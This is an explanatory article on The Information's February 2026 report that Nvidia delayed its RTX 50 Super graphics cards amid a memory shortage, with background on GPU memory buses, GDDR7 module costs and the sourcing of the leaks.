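# The Information's February 2026 report on Nvidia's delayed RTX 50 Super graphics cards

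## Nvidia's gaming cards and the memory they need

On 5 February 2026 The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that Nvidia would not release a new gaming graphics chip that year. The American company's chips train and run much of the world's AI. It also dominates the older and now much smaller business of graphics chips for gaming PCs, which it sells under the name GeForce. Two unnamed people told The Information that memory was short and that Nvidia's AI chips took priority. The product most directly affected was an unannounced update to the current GeForce RTX 50 cards, which the press calls the RTX 50 Super.

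### The chip and the card

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that draws the images of a game. A single frame has millions of pixels, and each can mostly be worked on independently, so a GPU has thousands of small cores running in parallel, where a PC's main processor has perhaps a dozen large ones. The arithmetic in a neural network can be split up in much the same way, which is how a games company came to supply the AI industry. According to *Business*, a chapter of Nvidia's annual report filed in February 2026, the company invented the GPU in 1999 and opened it to other kinds of computing in 2006. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won a well-known image recognition contest. Nvidia still develops its gaming and AI chips as one family. The name Blackwell covers both the GPUs in the RTX 50 cards and a generation of data centre GPUs, but the data centre chips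 have different designs and use a different kind of memory.

A graphics card is the finished product that a gamer buys and plugs into a PC. It consists of a GPU, memory, a circuit board and a cooler. People often call the whole card a "GPU", as Nvidia does in its advertising, but a GPU can be ready months before the memory needed to finish the card is available. Nvidia distinguishes the two in its technical paper on the Blackwell design. GB202 is a GPU, and the RTX 5090 is a card that contains it, with 170 of the chip's 192 core clusters in use. Nvidia can also use one GPU in more than one card. The RTX 5080 and the cheaper RTX 5070 Ti both contain the GB203, but the 5070 Ti has fewer working cores.

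Nvidia designs GPUs but owns no chip factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips other companies design), manufactures the RTX 50 GPUs on a process Nvidia calls 4N. Three other companies make most of the world's memory chips, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Samsung supplied the memory for the first RTX 50 desktop cards because its modules were ready for testing before those of the other two.

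Most of the cards come from board partners such as Asus and MSI, which buy GPUs from Nvidia and build cards around them, with their own coolers and often slightly higher clock speeds. NVIDIA (2025) named eleven such brands when it announced the RTX 50 series. Nvidia also sells some cards under its own name, called Founders Editions, and promised them for the 5090, 5080 and 5070 but not the 5070 Ti. Partners have to prepare boards and order parts well before a launch, so they tend to learn of a change of plan before the public does.

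### A new generation every two years

In the early 2000s Nvidia replaced its GeForce range about once a year, according to a 2026 TechSpot opinion piece. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 reportedly delayed until 2028* dates the current two-year cycle from the GeForce 10 cards of 2016, and TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026) also calls it a decade old. The launch dates roughly fit this cycle. The RTX 20 cards went on sale in September 2018, the RTX 30 in September 2020, the RTX 40 in October 2022 and the RTX 50 in January 2025. The last gap was more than 27 months, so the cycle had already begun to lengthen before the memory shortage.

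Overclock3D's *Nvidia delays next-gen RTX 60 series GPUs to 2028, report claims* quotes a passage from The Information that describes a major redesign every other year and, in the years between, "a more incremental redesign with greater memory and processing capabilities". Nvidia's actual releases have been less regular. The RTX 20 cards got their Super update less than ten months after launch, while the RTX 40 cards got theirs after fifteen months. The RTX 30 generation had no Super cards, though Nvidia added other models, such as the RTX 3090 Ti in 2022. A gamer could reasonably expect something new in the middle of a generation, but not on a fixed date.

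The RTX 40 Super series is the closest precedent for what people expected from the RTX 50 Super. Nvidia announced it on 8 January 2024 at CES, the annual consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Nvidia's announcement, *GeForce RTX 40 SUPER Series Graphics Cards Launching This January* (Burnes and Pacelli, 2024), describes three cards. The RTX 4070 Super came out on 17 January at $599, with 20% more computing cores than the 4070. The RTX 4070 Ti Super followed a week later at $799, with more cores than its predecessor and 16GB of memory instead of 12GB. The RTX 4080 Super came out on 31 January at $999, with more cores and slightly faster memory than the 4080.

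So only one of the three cards gained memory capacity. The main change with the 4080 Super was its price. The original 4080 had cost $1,199 at launch, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Nvidia confirmed the GeForce RTX 40 Super series*. Nvidia stopped making the 4080 and the 4070 Ti and replaced them with the Super versions, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA CES 2024 Announcements* (2024). An update of this kind therefore changes what buyers get for their money across the upper half of the range, even though the underlying chip design stays the same.

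The cards that an RTX 50 Super would update went on sale between January and July 2025. In their names, the first two digits give the generation, the last two give the rank within it, and "Ti" marks a step up. VRAM is the memory on the card. The memory bus is the set of data lines connecting it to the GPU, and engineers measure its width in bits.

| Card | On sale | VRAM | Memory bus | Launch price |
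|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 30 January 2025 | 32GB | 512-bit | $1,999 |
| RTX 5080 | 30 January 2025 | 16GB | 256-bit | $999 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 20 February 2025 | 16GB | 256-bit | $749 |
| RTX 5070 | 5 March 2025 | 12GB | 192-bit | $549 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 April 2025 | 8GB or 16GB | 128-bit | $379 or $429 |
| RTX 5060 | 19 May 2025 | 8GB | 128-bit | $299 |
| RTX 5050 | 1 July 2025 | 8GB | 128-bit | $249 |

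The 5090 has twice the memory of the 5080 and costs twice as much, and Nvidia sells no card between them. No card below the 5090 has more than 16GB.

### Memory, and how much of it fits on a card

Nearly all of the working memory in computers is DRAM, short for dynamic random-access memory. A DRAM chip holds each bit as an electric charge in a microscopic capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep renewing it, and the data is lost when the power goes off. But DRAM is fast and fairly cheap, and phones, PCs, AI servers and graphics cards all depend on it.

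The DRAM on a graphics card is called VRAM. The GPU uses it to store what it needs to draw the next frame, including the shapes in the scene, their textures and the unfinished image. When a game needs more memory than the card has, the GPU must fetch the rest from the PC's main memory over a far slower connection, and the game stutters. Running out of VRAM is an even bigger problem for AI programs. NVIDIA gives the example of FLUX.dev, an image generator that normally needs over 23GB, more than any RTX 50 card except the 5090 has. A version that stores the model's numbers in a less precise, four-bit form needs less than 10GB and fits on most RTX 50 cards.

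All the RTX 50 cards use GDDR7 memory except the 5050, which uses the older GDDR6. GDDR7 is a kind of DRAM designed for high bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second. The RTX 40 generation's faster memory, GDDR6X, sends data as pulses at one of four voltage levels, so each pulse carries two bits. GDDR7 uses three levels. Two pulses then have nine possible combinations, enough for the eight patterns of three bits, so each pulse carries one and a half bits. The memory can send these pulses faster because three levels are easier for the receiver to tell apart than four. On the RTX 5090, each data line carries 28 gigabits a second. With 512 lines and eight bits to a byte, the total is 1,792 gigabytes a second, compared with 1,008 for the RTX 4090.

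The width of the bus also decides how many memory modules a card can carry. The GPU reaches its memory through controllers, circuits on the chip that are each 32 bits wide. The GB202 has sixteen of them, and smaller GPUs have fewer in proportion to their narrower buses, as HWCooling, a hardware review site, explains. In the ordinary arrangement one controller serves one module. So:

- number of modules = bus width ÷ 32
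- VRAM = number of modules × capacity of each module

The GDDR7 modules on these desktop cards hold 2GB each, and each uses 32 bits of the memory bus. The RTX 5090 has a 512-bit bus, so it has 16 modules and 32GB. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* specifies a 256-bit bus for that card, which gives it eight modules and 16GB. The 5070 has a 192-bit bus, so it has six modules and 12GB. Nvidia cannot just add a ninth module to a 5080, because the GPU has no controller to connect it to.

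A wider bus would solve this, but the controllers are part of the chip, so a wider bus means a different and usually larger GPU. The RTX 4070 Ti had a 192-bit bus with six GDDR6X modules, which held at most 2GB each, for a total of 12GB. To reach 16GB, the RTX 4070 Ti Super needed eight modules and a 256-bit bus, so Nvidia gave it the bigger GPU from the 4080. Large chips are expensive, and Nvidia has lately tended to use narrower buses instead. TechSpot compares the GTX 1070 of 2016, which had a 256-bit bus and 8GB, with the RTX 5070, which has a 192-bit bus and 12GB. The newer card has more memory on fewer modules because each module holds twice as much. TechSpot attributes the narrower bus to Nvidia's refusal to accept lower profit margins as TSMC raised its prices. Manufacturing costs did rise, but TechSpot's account of Nvidia's motive is an opinion.

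Engineers can also attach two modules to each controller, one on either side of the circuit board. This arrangement, known as clamshell, doubles the capacity without changing the bandwidth. The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti have the same GPU and the same 128-bit bus, but one has four modules and the other uses clamshell to fit eight. The eight-module version cost $50 more at launch.

The simplest way to add memory is to replace a card's 2GB GDDR7 modules with 3GB ones, which provides 50% more memory with the same GPU and bus. Eight of them would give a 5080 24GB. When the RTX 50 series was new, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* suggested that 3GB modules could allow a 48GB successor to the 5090, or professional cards with 96GB in clamshell mode. The RTX 50 Super cards were also rumoured to use 3GB modules. Club386 notes that the RTX Pro 6000, a professional card,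 already has them. If the rumours were right, the new gaming cards needed the same modules as a much more expensive Nvidia product.

Nvidia's largest AI chips use HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, instead of GDDR7. To make HBM, the manufacturer stacks several DRAM chips, wires them together vertically and places the stack beside the GPU in the same package. The short distance leaves room for a thousand or more data lines per stack, compared with 32 for a GDDR7 module. This makes HBM faster, but it is also harder to make and much more expensive, so gaming cards don't use it. The two kinds of memory still compete for production capacity. HBM is made on the same production lines as other DRAM, as Club386 points out, and a line making HBM can't make memory for graphics cards at the same time.

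By late 2025, demand from AI data centres had made memory scarce. GDDR7 had become so expensive that rumours spread in November that Nvidia had cancelled the RTX 50 Super, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is reportedly still planning fabled RTX 50 Super series for 2026*. Many had expected the cards at CES in January 2026. Notebookcheck described this during 2025 as the overwhelming consensus, and Tom's Guide, in *Nvidia's RTX 50 SUPER GPUs looking to skip 2025 entirely*, inferred the date from the usual gap of about twelve months between a Super card and the one it updates.

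## What The Information reported, and on whose word

The Information published "Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage", an exclusive by Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu, on Thursday 5 February 2026. Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) to delay new gaming chip due to memory chip shortage* (2026), a three-line summary for traders, is timestamped 14:01 that day.

### Putting the article together

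Only the headline and first two paragraphs of The Information's report are free to read. What the public knows of the rest comes from other outlets' quotations and paraphrases. Overclock3D printed the longest extracts about the delayed update, and Club386 printed most of the same text. Both outlets and HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Push Back Launch Of RTX 50 Super* (2026) pointed to Reddit, where somebody had shared the text, so their agreement proves little.

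ZeroHedge (2026), a financial blog, quoted a different set of paragraphs and credited only The Information. The two sets of extracts share two sentences about the RTX 60, which match except for a typo. Bonifield (2026), in *Nvidia’s RTX 50-series Super refresh is delayed*, an article for The Verge, also quoted part of the same production passage as ZeroHedge, with identical wording, so the quotations are very probably genuine.

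ZeroHedge's own introduction is much less reliable. It identifies the RTX 60 as the product Nvidia would not release in 2026 and HBM as the memory in short supply. According to the paragraphs quoted beneath it, RTX 60 mass production was originally due to start at the end of 2027. Those paragraphs never mention HBM, which gaming cards don't use.

### The claims and their sources

Ma and Liu had two sources, but they did not credit both of them with everything.

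| Claim | Wording | Source given | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia will release no new gaming chip in 2026 | "won't release a new graphics chip for gamers this year" | Two people "with direct knowledge of the matter" | Free opening of the article |
| Nvidia had finished designing an update due in 2026 | "it had completed the new design" | The two people | Overclock3D, Club386 |
| In December 2025 managers told staff and suppliers of a delay | "delaying Kicker, without offering a new timeline" | The two people, credited one sentence later | Overclock3D, Club386, HotHardware |
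| Memory was part of the reason | "one reason was due to the global memory shortages" | The two people, on what managers said | Overclock3D, Club386, HotHardware |
| Nvidia is cutting production of current cards | "slashing production of its current line of gaming chips" | One of the people | ZeroHedge |
| The next generation will be late | "will also push back the release of Nvidia's next-generation gaming GPU" | None | Overclock3D, Club386, ZeroHedge |
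| The next generation had an earlier schedule | "originally scheduled to begin mass production at the end of 2027" | One of the people | Overclock3D, Club386, ZeroHedge |
| The next generation uses the Rubin design | "based on the upcoming Rubin chips" | None | ZeroHedge |

In the free opening, Ma and Liu also described 2026 as the first year in three decades without a new Nvidia gaming GPU. They gave no source for that either, but anyone can check it against Nvidia's past releases.

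The production cut has weaker support than the delay. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year* (2026) and GMT8 Press' *Nvidia delays the release of new gaming chips* (2026) both note that it came from only one of the two people. The other may have known nothing about production or declined to discuss it. There is no sign that the two disagreed.

The claim about the RTX 60 has the weakest sourcing. Ma and Liu attribute the original schedule to one person, but the sentence before that, which says the first delay pushes back the next generation, has no attribution. Perhaps a source told them this and they saw no need to repeat the credit, or perhaps they inferred it, since a company that postpones one product often postpones its successor.

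### Kicker and the December decision

The article's code name, Kicker, was new to the press. HotHardware had followed the rumours for months and had not heard it before. Ma and Liu described Kicker as an incremental update to the RTX 50 line, but none of the passages that outlets quoted contains the name "RTX 50 Super". Journalists inferred that Kicker was the RTX 50 Super. TechRadar's *Nvidia might not have any new gaming GPUs in 2026* (2026) treated this as beyond doubt, while Tom's Guide's *Nvidia won't release new gaming GPU for 'first year in three decades'* (2026) called it likely.

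Kicker was almost certainly the RTX 50 Super line. The Super cards were the only RTX 50 update people expected in 2026, and Ma and Liu placed Kicker in Nvidia's usual pattern of mid-generation updates. But the model names and memory sizes that most outlets published with the story came from earlier leaks. The quoted passages give the year Nvidia had meant to release Kicker, but no month or price.

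The two people said Nvidia had scheduled the update for 2026 and finished the design. In December 2025, they said, managers changed the plan and told employees and suppliers that Kicker was late, without giving a new date. Shortly before CES in January, Nvidia announced that it would present no new GPUs there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Report claims Nvidia will not be releasing any new RTX gaming GPUs*. That announcement is consistent with a decision made in December, but also with Nvidia never having planned to launch the cards at CES.

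If the design was complete, engineering trouble did not cause the delay, and Nvidia could bring the product back fairly quickly once it had the memory and its partners had built the cards.

The article's headline and first sentence attribute the delay to the memory shortage, but further down, managers call the shortage and the needs of the AI business "one reason", which implies there were others. The quoted passages don't name any. HotHardware suggested that Nvidia felt little pressure to hurry because its rival AMD had not seriously challenged its fastest cards. PC Gamer doubted that still more expensive cards with extra memory made much economic sense when prices were already so high. Both were guessing, though either consideration could have mattered to Nvidia alongside the price of memory.

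### Rubin and the next generation

Ma and Liu themselves named Rubin as the basis of the RTX 60. ZeroHedge quotes the sentence, which pairs the RTX 50 with Blackwell and the RTX 60 with Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware, rumours in January had already described a possible RTX 6090 based on Rubin.

The article's next sentence is about Rubin's AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in January 2026 that they were in mass production and would reach customers in the second half of the year. The original schedule for the RTX 60, the gaming version of Rubin, was therefore already nearly two years behind the AI version, and any further delay would widen that gap.

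### What the article left open

In the quoted passages, Nvidia has delayed Kicker, not cancelled it. Some retellings missed that distinction, including heise's *Nvidia Graphics Cards*, which reports that Nvidia scrapped the update for 2026 and describes it as apparently cancelled. Two people who heard "delayed" in December had no basis for reporting anything stronger. An open-ended delay can still become a cancellation, and a company may prefer the softer word when it speaks to suppliers who have spent money on preparations.

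Ma and Liu gave no figure for the production cut, as TechRadar pointed out, though their word "slashing" suggests a large one. TechRadar's figure of 15% to 20% and PC Gamer's of up to 40% came from earlier rumours. In the quoted passages, Ma and Liu also don't specify which RTX 50 cards Nvidia was cutting or when the cuts began.

They also did not give a new date for the RTX 60. HotHardware and TechRadar both noted this and inferred 2028 themselves, because mass production had been due to start at the end of 2027 and almost any delay would move it into the next year. heise wrongly attributed the 2028 date to The Information. Tom's Guide mistakenly presented the end of 2027, the original schedule, as the new one. Cards go on sale some time after mass production starts, and Club386 thought that even the original plan pointed to a launch in January 2028.

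In the quoted text, Ma and Liu also do not specify the kind of memory. They wrote of a shortage of memory chips and a need to "prioritize memory production" for Nvidia's AI business. Nvidia makes no memory, so this presumably refers to its suppliers' production. Ma and Liu do not explain in the quoted text whether Nvidia was diverting GDDR7 it had already secured or its suppliers were making less GDDR7. The result is the same for gamers, but Nvidia would have chosen the first and had little control over the second.

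### The Chinese buyers of gaming cards

According to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly won't release new graphics cards this year* (2026), the article compared gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue and its profit margins with those of the AI business. It also discussed customers who are not gamers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (2026) paraphrases this part most fully. US export controls limit China's access to Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, and universities, startups and the technology units of state-owned companies there have increasingly turned to Nvidia's latest gaming GPUs to train and run AI models. Because AI models need so much VRAM, the rumoured update would have suited these buyers at least as well as gamers.

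TrendForce's paraphrase includes no figures, but later events support the point. In August 2025 Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090D V2, a cut-down version of its top gaming card that complied with the export controls. China stopped granting import permits for it on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report retold in The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. The Next Web adds that Chinese AI buyers had been using the card in place of the H200, an Nvidia data centre chip they could not get.

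Asia Times quotes a columnist at Kdnet.net, a news outlet in Hainan, who wrote that many Chinese developers used the card to train and run AI models. Other commentators in the same article mention hobbyists who run open models such as Llama and DeepSeek at home. "Gaming" is therefore an imprecise name for the business Nvidia was holding back, because some of its customers were buying the cards for AI, though these accounts don't show how many gaming cards go to AI work in China.

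### What two people with direct knowledge can establish

Journalists usually write that a source has "direct knowledge" when the person took part in the events, saw the documents or heard the news first hand. The phrase does not identify the person's employer, rank or motive for talking. The Information has sometimes been more specific. When it reported in August 2024 that design flaws would delay Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, it also relied on two unnamed people, but Wong (2024), in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, reported that they helped produce the chip and its server hardware, which would explain how they knew about a flaw. The Information did not describe the work of its Kicker sources. Since managers had told both employees and suppliers, the two could have worked at Nvidia or at any of a number of other companies.

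The article still deserves more weight than an anonymous post. TechRadar had already heard from a leaker on X that Nvidia would release no gaming GPUs in 2026, and called The Information a more authoritative source for the same claim. Ma and Liu put their names to the article. Liu has continued to report on Nvidia's memory supply, and so has sources to keep and a record that readers can check. Liu and Liu's *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea*, for example, reported that the company was considering less memory than planned for an AI chip called Rubin Ultra.

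A second source also makes the report more credible, but how much more depends on whether the two learned the news separately. If both heard it in the same announcement from Nvidia's managers, their agreement is good evidence that the announcement was made but much weaker evidence of the reasons for the delay. Both would be repeating one explanation, and managers may choose an explanation that suppliers will accept without argument.

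The claim in the first sentence, that Nvidia "won't" release a new gaming chip in 2026, differs because it concerns the future. In February the two people could know what Nvidia planned, but not what it would decide in the summer if memory became cheaper. Ma and Liu seem to have allowed for this, since Bonifield writes that The Information itself pointed out that Nvidia could move the cards forward again, though no outlet quotes the sentence. TBPN Digest's *NVIDIA skips new gaming chips in 2026* (2026), a summary of a segment from a technology talk show, similarly says that Nvidia has moved quickly in the past and could still release a gaming chip later in 2026 if the memory situation improved. The digest doesn't attribute this to The Information, so it is weak support for Bonifield's account, but Bonifield had no obvious reason to invent the caveat.

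A year without a launch doesn't prove that Nvidia decided in December to delay the cards, because there would also have been no launch if Nvidia had never scheduled them. A surprise launch in the autumn would not have disproved the December decision either. Only Nvidia, its suppliers or their documents could settle whether the decision took place. Nvidia's spokesperson talked to The Information about tight memory supply but did not confirm the delay.

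## The RTX 50 Super delay and a year without a new gaming chip

Leakers had been circulating detailed specifications of the RTX 50 Super for months when Ma and Liu reported the delay in *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage*. Leakers publish unannounced product details, usually under a pseudonym and without naming sources. Nvidia has never announced the cards, so the public knows about them only from leakers, anonymous people at board partners and The Information's two sources.

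### The rumoured cards

The leaks describe three Super cards, each with 50% more memory than its existing counterpart.

| Card | Computing cores | VRAM | Memory bus | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 6,144 | 12GB | 192-bit | 672GB/s | 250W |
| RTX 5070 Super (rumoured) | 6,400 | 18GB | 192-bit | 672GB/s | 275W |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 8,960 | 16GB | 256-bit | 896GB/s | 300W |
| RTX 5070 Ti Super (rumoured) | 8,960 | 24GB | 256-bit | 896GB/s | 350W |
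| RTX 5080 | 10,752 | 16GB | 256-bit | 960GB/s | 360W |
| RTX 5080 Super (rumoured) | 10,752 | 24GB | 256-bit | 1,024GB/s | 415W |

HotHardware's *Did NVIDIA Cancel Its GeForce RTX 50 Super Refresh?* listed these Super figures in November 2025, and its *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs Reportedly Reach Partners* listed the same ones in July 2026. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 5070 Super* credits that card's figures to kopite7kimi, a leaker who specialises in Nvidia. Ma and Liu's sources said Nvidia had finished the design, which could explain why the figures didn't change, but they would also have stayed the same if everyone had kept copying the first leak.

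Most of the update is to the memory. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Have Reportedly Arrived At AIBs* (Khan, 2026) lists the Super cards with the same two GPUs as the existing cards, the GB203 and the smaller GB205. The 5080 already uses all 84 of the GB203's core clusters, so a 5080 Super could not have more. The 5070 uses 48 of the GB205's 50 clusters, and its Super version would use all 50, which accounts for the 4% increase in cores. The 5080 Super's memory would also be about 7% faster than the 5080's, while the other two Super cards would gain no bandwidth.

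The rise in power is harder to explain. Club386 attributes the 5070 Super's extra 25W to its larger memory modules. But the 5070 Ti Super would need an extra 50W with only two more modules than the 5070 Super and no additional cores, so the modules are probably not the whole reason. Notebookcheck's *RTX 50 Super GPUs may be delayed indefinitely* mentions higher clock speeds, which would account for some of the increase.

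A gamer whose games already fit in 16GB would therefore notice little difference between a 5080 and a 5080 Super. Without the 3GB modules, Nvidia has almost nothing to sell as an update, which is why the modules' price matters so much.

### What the extra memory would cost

Each memory module uses 32 bits of the bus, so the 5080 and 5070 Ti have room for eight modules and the 5070 has room for six. Switching to 3GB modules would raise the 5080 and 5070 Ti from 16GB to 24GB of memory and the 5070 from 12GB to 18GB.

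Two cheaper rumoured cards would also use 3GB modules. A 12GB RTX 5060 would have four and keep the current card's 128-bit bus. A 9GB RTX 5050 would have three, which implies a 96-bit bus, narrower than the existing 8GB card's.

In July 2026 VideoCardz, a graphics card news site, published memory module prices from an anonymous source. A 3GB module cost $60 to $70, and a 2GB module about $20. At those prices, the six or eight 3GB modules in a new card would cost $360 to $560 in total, which HotHardware presented as the increase in cost. The increase would be smaller because the new modules replace 2GB ones. For a 5080 Super, it would be about $160 less than the price of the new modules, since the card would not need the eight 2GB modules used in a 5080.

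| Card | Cost of 2GB modules | Cost of 3GB modules | Added cost | Added cost as a share of the existing card's launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Super | $120 | $360–420 | $240–300 | 44–55% of $549 |
| RTX 5070 Ti Super | $160 | $480–560 | $320–400 | 43–53% of $749 |
| RTX 5080 Super | $160 | $480–560 | $320–400 | 32–40% of $999 |

Even after the correction, the extra memory would cost about half as much as a whole 5070 did at launch. Shop prices would probably rise by more than the cost of the extra memory, because board partners and retailers usually set their margins as a percentage of cost. The 5080 Super looks the least hopeless of the three, since its buyers already pay the most and the extra memory would add the smallest percentage to its price.

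All of this depends on one person's prices in a fast-moving market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*, which drew on the same VideoCardz article, puts the 3GB module at triple the price in its headline but at "twice or thrice" further down. If the 3GB module cost only $40, the added cost for a 5080 Super would fall to $160.

Buyers were also paying more for 3GB modules than the extra capacity would justify. A 2GB module at $20 costs $10 per gigabyte, while a 3GB module at $60 to $70 costs $20 to $23. Makers of AI and professional products want the larger module too, and they can pay more for it. Nvidia could have added memory more cheaply by placing 2GB modules on both sides of the circuit board, known as a clamshell design. Sixteen 2GB modules would give a 5080 32GB for $320, while eight 3GB modules would give it 24GB for at least $480.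 But the clamshell card would need a new board, and it would have as much memory as the 5090 at perhaps half the price, which Nvidia has obvious reasons to avoid.

According to Tom's Hardware, in late 2025 Nvidia stopped selling its partners memory together with the GPU, so they would bear the cost of buying it themselves. (TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5000 Super GPUs rumored to be ready* still describes Nvidia as supplying both.) A partner that has to buy expensive modules and then sell the card near Nvidia's recommended price loses money on each one. Partners could therefore decline to build the card, and Nvidia would have launched a product that hardly anyone made.

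### The rumours before February 2026

Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super launch is "back on track"* traces talk of Super cards with more VRAM back to April 2025, before Nvidia had finished releasing the ordinary RTX 50 range. The expected date began to slip before memory became scarce. Some leakers had predicted a launch in the 2025 holiday season, but hongxing2020, a leaker on X, then said the cards would arrive in 2026. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 50 Series SUPER refresh 'delayed' to 2026* relayed this claim but reasonably objected that a company can't delay a product it hasn't announced a date for. Khan's *NVIDIA RTX 50 SUPER Series Rumored To Launch Between March And May* reports that the Chinese-language site Benchlife predicted, before CES 2026, a launch between March and May.

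The first cancellation rumour came in early November 2025 from Uniko's Hardware, an account on X. Its owner wrote that because of the shortage 3GB GDDR7 "can't make it to the consumer market for desktop", and that Nvidia had therefore cancelled the Super series. HotHardware and *GeForce RTX 50 Super refresh reportedly scrapped* (Ganti, 2025) both covered the claim, but neither had a second source.

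HotHardware couldn't tell whether Uniko's Hardware had inside information or had drawn a conclusion from the memory market. The research firm TrendForce had just reported that the price of DDR5 chips, a common PC memory, had jumped 30% in a week. HotHardware thought a delay was more likely than a cancellation, since Nvidia was selling every GPU it could get. It also noted that Nvidia has often launched products without enough stock to meet demand, as it did with the more expensive RTX 50 cards. HotHardware didn't take this point further, but a company willing to launch with too few cards doesn't have to wait for a shortage to end, so the price of the cards' memory modules may have mattered more than the number available.

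A leaker called MEGAsizeGPU responded shortly afterwards that Nvidia had delayed the cards to the third quarter of 2026, not cancelled them. Notebookcheck overstated the case when it wrote that this "effectively debunks" the earlier rumour, because it was one leaker's word against another's. MEGAsizeGPU posts on X as @Zed__Wang, and outlets use either name, so someone reading several sites can easily mistake one leaker for two who agree.

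Just before CES in January 2026, Nvidia told the public to expect no new GPUs at the show. According to Tom's Hardware, it was the first CES in five years without one. Nvidia gave no reason, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia's RTX 60 series GPUs will reportedly launch in the second half*. It had never acknowledged the Super cards, so it had no need to mention them. The announcement is the only event in this history that doesn't depend on an anonymous source.

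On 9 January Notebookcheck reported that Nvidia had told its partners the cards were on hold indefinitely. Its source was VideoCardz, which relied on a post on Board Channels, a Chinese forum where people in the PC hardware supply chain trade information. The poster gave the memory shortage as a main reason. Notebookcheck added two other factors: Nvidia could earn more by putting its GPUs into professional cards, and AMD's next generation was not due before the middle of 2027.

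Four weeks later Ma and Liu reported nearly the same thing. They wrote that Nvidia's managers had told staff and suppliers in December about a delay, without giving a new date. Their account includes details missing from Notebookcheck's version of the forum post, such as the code name Kicker and the finished design, so they weren't just repeating the post. But the anonymous poster could well have heard about the same message to suppliers.

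### Back on track, then on hold again

For the next four months the cards seemed to be gone. Then, on 5 June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a new post by the leaker MEGAsizeGPU, made just after Computex, the hardware trade show in Taipei. The post said the Super range was back on track for 2026 and might be joined by a 12GB RTX 5060. Club386 covered the same post, using the leaker's other name.

Moore's Law Is Dead, a YouTuber who publishes leaks, predicted in a video that the cards would launch in the fourth quarter of 2026. TweakTown found the video's specifications identical to those the YouTuber had given the previous September, apart from small changes to the predicted gaming performance. Benchlife instead expected Nvidia to announce the cards at CES in January 2027. Notebookcheck noted that Benchlife gave no source for this, but supposed that the site had industry insiders. According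 to Tech4Gamers' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Reportedly Delayed Until CES 2027*, Benchlife's main reason was the availability of 3GB modules.

The two dates in the June leaks, a launch late in 2026 and an announcement in the first days of 2027, may be only a few weeks apart, so the leaks conflict less than the headlines suggested. The leakers all thought Nvidia had revived the project. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super GPUs may launch in early 2027* noted that either date would make this the longest wait yet between a GeForce generation and its Super update. January 2027 would be two years after the first RTX 50 cards, while the RTX 40 Super came fifteen months after the first RTX 40 cards.

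In mid-July, VideoCardz published the article with the module prices. Its anonymous source said that one unnamed board partner had already received RTX 50 Super "graphics cards", and that Nvidia had put them on hold because 3GB modules cost too much. At least six articles on other sites followed, all based on this one source.

News outlets disagree about what the partner had received. Notebookcheck wrote that the cards were finished and that the partner had retail hardware. HotHardware also thought they were past the prototype stage. TechRadar assumed that "graphics cards" meant GPU chips, because Nvidia normally sends its partners chips. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs reportedly delayed due to GDDR7 pricing* also says the partners have chips, which they can't turn into cards because they lack affordable memory.

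TechRadar and KitGuru have the better reading. A finished card includes its memory, so if memory prices are the obstacle, most of the cards cannot exist yet, though the partner may have had a few complete samples for testing. Having the GPUs would also be a small step if the leaks are right that the Super cards use the GB203 and GB205, which Nvidia has been shipping since early 2025. HotHardware mentions another sign of preparation, the recent appearance of the Super models in power supply maker Seasonic's online calculator, but Seasonic could have taken those entries from the same leaks.

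Tom's Hardware inferred from the hold that Nvidia had set an internal release date and was now moving it. That may be right, but a company can also send out GPUs early without having committed to a date.

### The 24GB RTX 5080

In October 2026 the rumours focused on a 24GB version of the RTX 5080. In *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model*, Silva relayed MEGAsizeGPU's claim that Nvidia would offer this card to high-end gamers and reserve the 5090's GPU for professional cards. Lilly (2026) reported in *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* that a poster on a site affiliated with Board Channels said the 24GB card would replace the 16GB one, perhaps in January 2027. The poster and MEGAsizeGPU may have had separate information, or one may have read the other.

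A 24GB RTX 5080 is not necessarily the RTX 5080 Super. The earlier leaks gave the Super faster memory and 55W more power as well as 24GB. A card that kept the old name might have gained only the larger memory modules, and Nvidia could have swapped it in without a formal Super launch. The difference between the two would have been slight for a buyer. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super GPU is canned, rumor claims* treats them as the same card. Lilly calls the 24GB card a refreshed RTX 5080 but discusses it as one of the models in the Super update.

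If there was such a plan, it lasted only a few weeks. On 2 November, Lilly (2026) relayed a report that board partners had received neither design materials nor test kits, in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock*. Without these, partners could hardly have cards in shops by January. The report is hard to reconcile with the claim that a partner had finished Super cards in July. Either the July source meant GPUs rather than finished cards, or the 24GB 5080 was a different design, or one of the two reports was wrong.

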